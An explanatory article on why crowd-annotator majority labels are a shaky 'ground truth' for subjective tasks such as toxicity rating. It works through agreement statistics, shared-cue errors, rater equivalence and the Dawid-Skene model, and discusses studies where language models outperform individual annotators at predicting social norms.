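# When human labels stop being ground truth: language models that surpass crowd annotators on subjective tasks

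## How do crowd labels come to be treated as ground truth?

Machine learning depends heavily on examples that people have labelled. A company that wants software to find abusive comments first pays people to mark a few thousand comments as abusive or acceptable, then uses those comments to build and test the software. The people who assign the labels are annotators, and those who find the work through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are crowd workers. Researchers commonly call the labels "ground truth", meaning the answers they check everything else against.

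The term "ground truth" suits tasks with a clear correct answer, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign. It fits less well on subjective tasks, which call for judgement or taste, such as rating toxicity, naming the emotion in a message or picking the better of two answers. Nobody can look up the correct answer there, so researchers ask several people and use the answer most of them choose. Large language models can now do the same labelling, and on some tasks they may do it better than crowd workers. In that case, the labels used to evaluate a model are worse than the model's own. How much this matters depends on why people trusted the crowd labels in the first place.

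### From a comment to a gold label

*"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used a set of 3,481 Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments on political news that Wu and colleagues had collected. Harmful comments are uncommon, so Wu and colleagues used scores from an existing classifier to select a batch with more of them than a random sample would have. One comment in the set warns that any pastor "pushing the shot" needs checking and suggests finding a new church.

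The definition given to workers described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make readers want to leave the discussion. To qualify, a worker had to live in the United States, have finished at least 1,000 tasks on the platform with an acceptance rate of 98% or more, and answer three qualification questions correctly. Five workers judged each comment, choosing True or False separately for "toxic", "hateful" and "offensive". Each worker could label up to 100 comments.

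Li and colleagues then labeled a comment toxic if at least three of its five answers were True, and not toxic otherwise. If the comment about the pastor drew three Trues and two Falses, it would enter the dataset with the same label as a comment that drew five Trues. Li and colleagues considered treating the vote count as a probability but decided against it, partly because five answers are few and partly because it is hard to know whom the workers represent. In all, they labeled 803 of the 3,481 comments toxic.

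The result of such a vote is a gold label, the label that a dataset treats as correct. Both the term and the three-out-of-five rule are older than this dataset. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) applied them to pairs of sentences, where annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. With three options, five votes can split without a majority, which happened for about 2% of pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) followed the same rule and recommended leaving pairs without a majority out of standard evaluations, which removes the most divisive items from the test. A True-or-False task keeps such items, because five votes between two options always produce a majority.

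The answers workers can choose from also affect the label. The rating sheet in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) offered four: very toxic, toxic, not toxic and "I'm not sure", the last for comments whose toxicity might depend on context. Some workers might well have chosen "I'm not sure" for the pastor comment. So it helps to distinguish the gold label from the true label. The true label, usually written Y, is the correct answer for an item under a stated definition of correctness, whether or not anyone can observe it. A gold label is an estimate of Y and can be a rough one.

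### What people do with gold labels

One way researchers treat crowd labels as ground truth is by training models on them. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected more than 100,000 crowd-labelled Wikipedia comments, used them to train a classifier for personal attacks, and ran it over 63 million comments. The classifier could learn any habits of judgement the crowd workers shared and apply them at that scale.

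Gold labels are also used to score models. Wulczyn and colleagues measured their classifier against crowd workers and rated it as good as the combined judgement of three. Li and colleagues counted ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) as accurate whenever it agreed with most of the workers, which it did about 80% of the time. Under that definition, no model can be more accurate than the majority. ChatGPT put the probability that the pastor comment was toxic at 0.8. If three of the five workers had chosen False, ChatGPT's answer would have been counted as wrong, even if it was better justified. Li and colleagues put "ground-truth" in quotation marks and conceded that establishing actual ground truth would take expert knowledge.

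The third use is in deciding workers' pay. For the 2017 sentence corpus, the researchers labelled 1% of the validation items themselves and gave a worker a $1 bonus for each match. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, from the documentation of an older version of Mechanical Turk's programming interface, describes a method that doesn't require anyone to produce trusted answers. The platform compares workers with one another and can automatically approve or reject work according to how often it matches the majority. In Amazon's example, three workers answer questions about what seems to be a piece of clothing. The worker who writes "sweater" where the other two write "coat" scores 66%, and the score does not depend on what the garment actually was. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*, for the newer interface, still lists the same policy. A worker whose answers are rejected can also lose future work,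 since requesters like Wu and colleagues hire only people with a 98% acceptance rate.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, sets out the textbook reasoning. Annotation guidelines are supposed to determine a correct label for each item, but researchers have no list of correct labels to check the annotators against. Instead, they check whether different people applying the same guidelines produce the same labels. If the labels differ, the process is unreliable and there is little reason to expect correct labels from it. Agreement means the process is reliable. Artstein calls reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness, but in practice people often treat it as sufficient.

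They have some excuse, because under favourable conditions agreement is very strong evidence. Suppose five annotators each give the true label 80% of the time, and suppose their mistakes are independent, so that one annotator's mistake on a comment tells you nothing about whether the next will also slip. The majority is right when five, four or three of them are right:

- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277
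- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048

The total is 0.9421, so when each annotator is wrong one time in five, the majority is wrong about one time in seventeen. With fifteen such annotators, the majority is right 99.6% of the time. This is the arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem, and it explains much of the appeal of crowdsourcing. A buyer can make up for mediocre annotators by hiring more.

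With the same numbers, a larger majority is more likely to be right. When all five annotators agree, they are right 99.9% of the time, but a three-to-two majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single annotator. A gold label that records only the winning answer leaves out the size of the majority.

The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that each annotator does better than chance. If each of five annotators is right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than using a single annotator. Annotators who average 80% accuracy over a whole dataset can still be right only 40% of the time on a difficult class of comments, such as sarcastic ones.

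The other assumption, that errors are independent, is easier to miss. Artstein asks that annotators work independently, meaning they should not discuss cases with one another. Researchers can arrange that, but the calculation requires statistical independence, which is a stronger condition. Two annotators who never communicate may still misread a comment in the same way because they bring similar ideas to it.

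### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. But annotators also agree by chance, and they do so very often when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein gives the example of annotators searching a text of about 19,000 words and symbols for a phenomenon that covers some 200 of them. If two annotators each marked 200 entirely different words and symbols, their raw agreement would still be about 98%.

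Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In his smallest example two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so Dₒ is 0.4. Between them they used fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from those twenty differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095. The observers agreed on 60% of the items and did barely better than chance. For Artstein's two annotators with their 200 non-overlapping finds, the same formula gives an alpha of about −0.01.

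Raw agreement and alpha also diverge in real projects. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Their raw agreement was 90.0% on texts about commercial issues and 88.0% on fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.372 for commercial issues and 0.734 for fiscal policy. The alpha formula implies that chance alone would have produced disagreement on about 16% of comparisons for commercial issues and 45% for fiscal policy. So 10% disagreement is unimpressive for commercial issues, while 12% is quite good for fiscal policy. Low alphas on rare categories should also be read cautiously, because with only 100 texts a single changed label can move the figure a lot.

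Scoring workers by raw agreement can also discourage careful labeling. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that if only 5% of messages are toxic, a worker may score higher by always answering "not toxic" than by reading the messages.

Artstein reports that computational linguists have mostly settled on an alpha of 0.8 as the mark of reliable labels, with somewhat lower values acceptable in some circumstances. Toxicity labels can fall well short of that. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators reached 0.56 on toxicity after three rounds of training, and the project settled disputed labels by majority vote.

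A high alpha can also mislead, because it averages over easy and hard items. Artstein describes two annotators who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Their alpha was 0.859 overall, but 0.936 on direct answers and 0.137 on evasive ones. They could tell the two kinds of reply apart but not reliably rank the evasive ones. Toxicity data could easily show the same pattern, with near-perfect agreement on slurs and pleasantries and very little on the comments in between.

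### What voting removes and what it leaves

A random error is one that an annotator makes alone, by misclicking, skimming or getting tired. Other annotators are unlikely to slip on the same comment, so the vote usually cancels it. The results in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) look like this kind of cancelling: individual crowd annotators agreed with each other less than their majority vote agreed with experts. (This shows the vote moving towards the experts, who may have mistakes of their own.)

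A shared error is a mistake that annotators make because they all rely on the same misleading cue or belief. For example, if five workers label a comment containing a coded insult that none of them knows, all five will mark it as harmless, and so would a sixth.

Suppose the five annotators are still each right 80% of the time, but all five mislabel the same 10% of comments and make their other mistakes independently. The majority is then right 89.0% of the time instead of 94.2%, and adding annotators who mislabel those same comments cannot raise it above 90%. Yet raw agreement between two annotators rises from 68% to 82%, so a researcher looking only at agreement would prefer this crowd, even though its gold labels are worse.

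Weighting annotators by their reliability does not obviously help. The classic method, from Dawid and Skene in 1979, starts with a guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. It estimates reliability from the labels themselves, so the one worker who recognises a coded insult looks error-prone.

Shared errors may also do more harm in training than scattered ones. Artstein discusses experiments by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from labels with many evenly spread errors but badly from labels with fewer errors that followed a pattern. The errors were artificial, so, as Artstein says, the experiments show that this can happen but not how often it happens with real annotators.

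Shared errors are a flaw in a mostly sound method while people are the best judges available. If a language model becomes the better judge, its answers will also contain much of what annotators get right, and the agreement that remains among annotators after accounting for those answers may be largely error. Zhang and colleagues score crowd workers by this remaining agreement. They acknowledge that if models far surpass people, these correlations "may no longer reflect the ground truth", and that their method "could mistakenly reward incorrect correlations".

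## What could it mean for a model to beat people at a subjective judgement?

A model scored against the workers' majority label can at best match it, so a claim that a model judges better than annotators requires another standard for the true label. Four standards are plausible for subjective tasks: a fact that people judge by impression, the category that a written codebook implies, the average judgement of a defined population, and a person's own preference.

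A single comment, such as the warning about pastors "pushing the shot", can raise all four questions. Whether it makes readers leave the discussion is a fact that a platform could measure. Whether the word "unreasonable" in the workers' instructions covers this sort of warning is a question about the definition. How rude Americans find the comment on average is a question about a population, and whether one particular reader minds it is for her to say. A worker who ticks True could be answering any of these questions, and a model could beat the worker at some but not others.

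### A fact that people judge by impression

Some tasks feel subjective only because annotators have just their impressions to rely on. When annotators guess from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it, the author knows the answer. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the similar example of radiologists who disagree about a scan. A biopsy or long-term follow-up will eventually show whether there is a tumour.

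"Better" has its ordinary meaning here. Y doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so a model can be right when most or even all annotators are wrong. A claim that the model is better is also fairly easy to check. Resnick and colleagues advise people with this kind of task to get the real answers for at least a sample of items rather than substitute human labels.

### The category a codebook implies

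A codebook is the set of written definitions and rules that annotators apply. If Y is whatever follows from those rules, annotators can again be wrong together. Suppose a codebook counts every slur as toxic, even inside a quotation, and five tired workers read a comment that quotes a slur and all label it non-toxic. All five are wrong, and a model that applies the rule consistently will beat them.

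But a codebook only settles the cases its rules cover. A researcher can remove the ambiguity with rules anyone can replicate, such as counting keywords. Nakamura and colleagues note, however, that such rules typically fail to capture the concept the researcher cared about. They conclude that any codebook that is both usable and valid leaves some texts open to more than one reading. Those texts have no true label under the codebook, so no annotator, human or model, can be more accurate than another on them. A model that always resolves them the same way is still more consistent than people, which is useful.

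An annotator can also follow a codebook perfectly and measure the wrong thing. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how political scientists use language models, argues that human-coded gold standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks. It then matters more whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a codebook is meant to settle a case. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a platform that bans "dehumanizing" posts. The policy could fix a yes or no for every post, in which case a 60–40 split among raters just means that the post is hard to judge. Or it could offer general guidance, in which case a post that 90% of raters call dehumanizing is more dehumanizing than one that 60% do. On the second reading, the thing to measure is the share of people who would say yes, rather than some further fact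 that the votes are evidence of.

### The average judgement of a population

That share is an average judgement, and so is the mean rudeness rating American adults would give a comment. For judgements like these, the whole population's average rating is correct by definition. If hardly any American adults recognise a coded insult, their average rating will be mild and "mild" is the true label, even though it would be an error under a codebook that lists the insult. Five annotators can still agree on a wrong label if they resemble one another more than they resemble the population.

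They can also be wrong because five is a small sample. Suppose people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point. The mean of n randomly chosen raters then misses the population average by a typical amount, the standard error, of 1/√n:

- five raters: 1/√5 = 0.447
- eleven raters: 1/√11 = 0.302
- twelve raters: 1/√12 = 0.289

A model with a typical error of 0.3 comfortably beats the average of five raters, narrowly beats the average of eleven, and loses to the average of twelve. It can beat a small group without any insight that people lack, as long as it is closer to the overall average than the group's own average is. Most datasets have only a handful of raters per item.

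The raters may also come from the wrong population. If crowd workers as a group rate comments 0.4 points more harshly than American adults do, averaging more of them never brings the error below 0.4, so a model with a smaller error beats a panel of any size.

When the raters come from the right population, the best estimate combines their ratings with the model's, even if the model is more accurate than they are. If their errors are independent, the best estimate weights each by one over its squared error, which is 5 for the five raters together and 1/0.09 = 11.1 for the model. The combined error is 1/√16.1, or about 0.25, which is as good as sixteen raters.

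### Stating a model's quality as a number of raters

Resnick and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general measure, which they first called survey equivalence and now call rater equivalence. It is the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement does as well as the model. Nobody has to know the population's real average to compute it, but several people must have labelled each item. The steps are:

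1. For each item, hold back one rater's label.
2. Draw a panel of k other raters, combine their labels into a prediction of the held-back label, and score the prediction. Average over many such draws.
3. Repeat for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The scores form a "power curve", which normally rises with k because larger panels predict better.
4. Score the model against held-back labels in the same way, and find the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

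Rater equivalence can be a fraction. A value of 1.96 means the model does as well as a panel with two raters on 96% of the items and one on the rest. If squared error were the score, the model with an error of 0.3 would have a rater equivalence of about 11.1.

Step 2 matters because a poor way of combining the panel's labels makes people look weak and the model look strong. Resnick and colleagues recommend basing the panel's prediction on how raters labeled other items. For example, if the next rater gave a positive label to 90% of items that had two positive labels and one negative, the panel should predict a positive with probability 0.9. They tried this on a game in which people chose between two images from Reddit, with the site's net upvotes as the "model". The upvotes were worth 2.39 raters with this method, but seemed to be worth 11.41 when the panel's raw vote shares served as its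 prediction. Raw shares imply near certainty after a single vote, and the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Resnick and colleagues' other two cases differ widely. A classifier that predicted how many people would call a news event "certainly accurate" was worth 0.48 raters, about as informative as asking one person about half of the events. Wulczyn and colleagues found that their Wikipedia personal-attack classifier did better than groups of three people but worse than groups of five. By Resnick and colleagues' measure, it was worth 7.63 raters after its probabilities were adjusted to match observed frequencies, and 4.24 without that adjustment. The confidence intervals are wide. Wulczyn and colleagues also scored against a ten-person majority, on a sample with extra comments from blocked users, whereas Resnick and colleagues scored against one person at a time on a random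 sample.

They prefer single raters because a majority vote exaggerates consensus. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a set toxic. A classifier that always answers "toxic" would agree with 60% of people on each comment, but it would score close to 100% against the majority vote of a very large panel.

Rater equivalence works much better for measuring a population's judgement than for establishing a fact. The held-back label comes from the same pool as the panel, so if everyone in the pool shares a misconception, a model with that misconception gets credit for it.

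### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Models can track average moral judgements. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which is sceptical about using models in place of human participants, cites an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. But we can't tell from this correlation whether an individual person would have tracked the average any better.

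Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each model five times per scenario to estimate the average American rating, and averaged its answers. They then measured how far each model's estimates and each participant's ratings were from the group's average.

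| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Little of the gap comes from the models being able to answer in decimals when the participants could not. GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants with its answers rounded to whole numbers.

Beating every participant is less impressive than it sounds, because one person is a very small sample. The standard error of a scenario's average was typically 0.32 points with about 40 ratings, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points among individuals. If errors are roughly bell-shaped, the mean of n people misses by about 1.6/√n points on average, which matches GPT-4.5's average error of 0.68 at between five and six people. The survey averages also contain some error, which inflates the model's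 measured error, so the equivalent number of people may be slightly higher. GPT-4.5 was probably about as accurate as the average of six raters, which is still more than the five used for a typical gold label.

A bigger worry is that the models predicted an average, while the participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already a person's estimate of a shared norm, which is plausible but hardly certain. The same four researchers then ran a fairer test, in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), where six models and 320 people all estimated the average. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though the question was about an average.

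The follow-up also found that people's errors were idiosyncratic and largely cancelled out in the average, while models' errors were similar across runs and models, so averaging models helped little. In the 2025 data, different models' errors had also correlated, at 0.29 to 0.60. GPT-4.5, for example, rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, and Claude and Gemini also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. Because people and models made different errors, combinations of the two did substantially better than either alone, as expected if their errors were independent.

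The evidence above concerns only Americans. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate average ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with correlations averaging between 0.23 and 0.33. None of the four reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, with prompts in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The survey samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students,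 but the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full samples. A claim that a model beats people at judging norms therefore needs to specify which society's norms it covers.

A good estimate of what people think also doesn't show whether they are right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reception of Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected partly to the suggestion that such a model could become a source of moral judgement, when it had only learned to reproduce the judgements in its data.

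### When disagreement is information

If half of a population rates a joke 1 and the other half rates it 9, a model that predicts 5 matches the average exactly but matches nobody's rating. For this reason, some researchers think the average is the wrong target. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that annotators' answers can reflect a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes the case for language data generally. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right, and she wants datasets to keep every annotator's label instead of only the one selected as correct.

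Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement looks like noise. They collected 50 ratings for each of 500 pairs of sentences, on a slider that ran from "the second sentence is definitely false, given the first" to "definitely true". If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should form a single hump around the true label. For each pair, the researchers fitted two statistical models to most of the ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had set aside. The model that could use several curves did as well or better on nearly all pairs, and on 20% of pairs its second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. In one of these pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. On most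 pairs, though, the ratings gathered around one value.

Raters disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. This suggests that a lack of context doesn't explain the disagreement, though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as exploratory because longer texts also demand more of the rater.

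A lot of disagreement comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and the researchers who argue that disagreement can reflect real variation accept this. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski first discarded the work of 14 raters whose answers barely tracked anyone else's. Plank counts attention slips as errors and calls separating errors from real variation an open challenge. Vague instructions also cause disagreement, and Nakamura and colleagues found that people agreed more after a vague codebook was clarified.

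The two-humps test can detect inattention, which tends to scatter answers, but it can't rule out a vague instruction. If half the annotators take "toxic" to mean rude and the other half take it to mean harmful, their answers will form two distinct groups that new annotators will reproduce. Researchers can check for this by rewriting the instruction and seeing whether the groups merge. If they do, the annotators disagreed about what the question meant, and there may well be a single true label.

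If the groups remain, the natural target is the whole distribution of answers, meaning how many people would give each one. Current models seem to be worse at predicting this distribution than at predicting the average. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which model and human averages were almost perfectly correlated, yet the model's ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. A model can therefore estimate the average better than nearly everyone and still poorly represent how people differ.

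### A person's own preference

In some tasks the label is supposed to record one person's preference, such as which of two answers she would rather have received. The label is then true only if it matches her preference. A model may predict her preference better than any other annotator or a majority vote could, but if it predicts the first answer and she really prefers the second, the model is wrong.

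Knowing the local norm is not enough to make such predictions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked people in several countries what they would do and what they thought was socially appropriate. Participants in Brazil and India left more room for personal preference in their own behaviour than they believed the norm did, while those in the United States and South Africa left less. A model that predicted that each person would follow their country's norm would therefore err in a consistent direction within each country.

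A rater's report can differ from her actual preference, because she may not look properly or may click the wrong button. Resnick and colleagues concede that their method assumes this doesn't distort the labels. Suppose a rater comparing two answers reports her considered preference 90% of the time, and her errors are independent. If she compares the same two answers twice, her reports will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that always identified her considered preference would match her second report 90% of the time, so it would predict that report better than her own first report does.

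In that limited sense, a model can beat a person at stating her own preference. Resnick and colleagues mention 2021 work by Gordon and others that moves in this direction by estimating each rater's underlying judgement from patterns across many ratings and treating the label she gave as a noisy version of it. Correcting her label this way is reasonable if she misclicked, but it is harder to defend if she looks again, understands the question and gives the same answer, because then the only evidence against her answer is the model's prediction.

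People also change their minds. Someone may judge a news report credible on Monday and not credible on Wednesday, after new facts have come out. Both labels can accurately record what she thought at the time, and a model that predicted Wednesday's label on Monday would not have shown that Monday's was a mistake. Whoever scores the model has to decide first which judgement it should predict.

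## How can annotators agree with one another and still be wrong?

Suppose a codebook counts a comment as toxic if it demeans someone, whatever words it uses, but the annotators are in a hurry and mostly check for swear words. Swearing is a poor guide, since friends swear at each other and many demeaning comments are polite. But because all the annotators rely on it, they will often agree even when they are wrong.

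### The shared-cue example

Some simple numbers show how far agreement and accuracy can come apart:

- Half of all comments are toxic, so the true label Y is a fair coin.
- Swearing points to the true label 60% of the time. A swear word appears in 60% of toxic comments and 40% of non-toxic ones.
- Each annotator follows this cue 90% of the time, answering "toxic" if there is a swear word and "not toxic" if there isn't. The other 10% of the time she gives the opposite answer, independently of what the other annotators do.

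Suppose two annotators choose between two labels, and each independently follows the same cue 90% of the time. The cue points to the correct label 60% of the time. The annotators agree when both follow the cue or both depart from it, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. But each annotator is right only when she follows a correct cue or departs from a wrong one, which happens 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, not much more often than if she guessed at random.

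The usual agreement statistics don't detect this problem. Chance disagreement here is 50%, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64, higher than the 0.56 that trained annotators reached on toxicity in the TRuST project. Training the annotators to follow the cue 95% of the time would raise alpha to 0.81, just above the level that computational linguists usually ask for, but would raise accuracy by only one percentage point, to 59%.

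A majority vote doesn't help much either. Let m be the probability that the majority follows the cue. The majority is then right with probability 0.6m + 0.4(1 − m), or 0.4 + 0.2m. With five annotators, m is the chance that at least three follow the cue:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

So the majority of five is right 59.8% of the time. Adding more annotators brings m closer to 1, but even at m = 1, a crowd of this kind would be right only 60% of the time.

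Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, as a jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Condorcet's theorem assumes that jurors' votes are independent once we know whether the defendant is guilty. But jurors all see the same evidence, so their votes are at best independent once we know what the evidence is. If the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it may fool all of them. Adding jurors averages out mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't correct faults in the evidence itself. Dietrich and List contrast this with earlier models in which some jurors copy an opinion leader, where dependence usually just means that more jurors are needed to get close to certainty.

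They also illustrate the dependence with a jury trial. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and heard that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. In the shared-cue example, an annotator has a 42% chance of mislabelling a toxic comment. If ten annotators have already called it non-toxic, it almost certainly contains no swear word, and the eleventh has a 90% chance of being wrong.

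Jurors in Dietrich and List's model have only the evidence to go on, so even an ideal juror couldn't be more accurate than that evidence allows. Annotators, however, can read the whole comment. The 60% limit comes from relying on swearing, and a person or model that also uses the rest of the comment can exceed it.

### Two models ranked the wrong way round

Two models now label the same comments. One uses the whole comment and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the swearing cue is misleading. The other just flags swear words, so it is right 60% of the time. A researcher who can't see the true labels compares both models' labels with the majority label of five annotators.

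The better model matches the majority if both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.598 + 0.2 × 0.402 = 0.559

The word-flagging model matches the majority label whenever the majority follows the cue, which happens 99.1% of the time. The researcher would therefore conclude that the word-flagging model is nearly perfect and that the better model is close to useless. Even a model that was always right would score only 59.8%.

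| | Right about the true label | Matches the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the whole comment | 80% | 56% |
| Model that flags swear words | 60% | 99% |

The gold labels still rank models correctly when the models' errors have nothing to do with swearing, though the gaps between scores are much smaller than the gaps in accuracy. A model that is right 55% of the time would match the majority 51% of the time, so it would score only 5 points below the 80% model despite being 25 points less accurate. The ranking reverses when one of the models relies on the same cue as the annotators.

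Whether label errors change the ranking also depends on how good the other model is. Suppose the only alternative to the word-flagger were the 55% model. The word-flagger would score higher against the gold labels, and this ranking would be correct because its true accuracy is 60%. If a developer then replaced the 55% model with the 80% one, the word-flagger would still score higher, but the ranking would now be wrong. About 40% of the human labels are wrong in both comparisons, but those errors put the worse model first only in the second.

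Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, complain that benchmarks often confuse the two columns in the table above. The paper uses agreement only to bound accuracy, under further assumptions about people's errors.

### Why the labels can't reveal the problem

Even a careful statistician couldn't spot the shared cue in the labels. In a hypothetical second crowd, annotators read every comment properly, ignore swearing, and are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of five of them is right 99.1% of the time, but this crowd produces exactly the same pattern of labels as the crowd that follows the cue.

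| "Toxic" votes out of five | Share of comments, for either crowd | Truly toxic, if the crowd is careful | Truly toxic, if the crowd follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.5% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 99.9% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 90.0% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 10.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| 0 | 29.5% | 0.0% | 40.0% |

The top row gives the share of comments with five "toxic" votes. In the careful crowd, half of the comments are toxic, and all five annotators call such a comment toxic with probability 0.9⁵. The other half are non-toxic, and all five wrongly call such a comment toxic with probability 0.1⁵. The share is therefore ½(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵), or 29.5%. In the crowd that follows the cue, half of the comments contain a swear word, so the calculation is the same, with "contains a swear word" in place of "is toxic". It doesn't use the 60%, so the labels would look the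 same whether the cue were right half the time or all the time.

The same is true of every other pattern of votes, including which annotator disagreed with which. More comments or more annotators would only give the researcher a more precise estimate of the same frequencies. Anything she calculates from the labels alone will be the same for both crowds, including raw agreement, alpha, and the payments under a scheme such as correlated agreement, which rewards annotators for matching on the same item more than they match across different items.

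Adding the better model's labels to the data won't show a researcher who trusts her annotators that they are wrong. The model agrees with the cue 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time, so the data look just as they would if the crowd were careful and the model were mediocre, right only 56% of the time.

By comparing several good models, the researcher could tell that they have something in common that the annotators lack. If errors are independent, two models that are each right 80% of the time agree with each other 68% of the time, while two that are each right 56% of the time agree only 51% of the time. But she couldn't tell whether what the good models share is the truth or a misleading cue of their own. A shared misleading cue is a real possibility, since different models' errors on social norms are correlated.

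### What the Dawid-Skene model recovers

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method to estimate observers' reliability from patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true response may be unavailable. Their model treats the true label as a hidden variable and estimates it together with each observer's error rates.

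Applied to comments, the model assumes that each comment has a hidden label t, which is "toxic" or "not toxic", and that π(t) is how common each label is. Each annotator i has her own error rates: Γᵢ(x | t) is the probability that she answers x when the hidden label is t. Once t is fixed, annotators make their errors independently. The probability of a particular set of five answers is then

Pr(x₁, …, x₅) = Σₜ π(t) × Γ₁(x₁ | t) × … × Γ₅(x₅ | t)

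Dawid and Skene use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm to find the values of π and Γ that make the observed labels most probable. The algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each comment is toxic and estimating the error rates, and it stops when the fit no longer improves.

This works well for the careful crowd. With enough comments, the estimated error rate for each annotator will be close to the real 10%. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favor of its label by 9, so if four annotators say "toxic" and one says "not toxic", the odds that the comment is toxic are 9³, or 729 to 1. The crowd that follows the cue produces the same labels, so the method gives the same 729 to 1, even though the real odds for that crowd are about 3 to 2.

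Dawid and Skene's method recovers the cue because it assumes that annotators err independently once the hidden label is known. The hidden label must therefore account for all the agreement between annotators, which the true label can't do in the shared-cue example. On toxic comments, each annotator answers "toxic" 58% of the time, so if their errors were independent, two annotators would both say "toxic" on 0.58² = 34% of these comments. They actually both say it on 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 49%. The presence of a swear word accounts for all of this agreement, so it fits the data better than the true label does.

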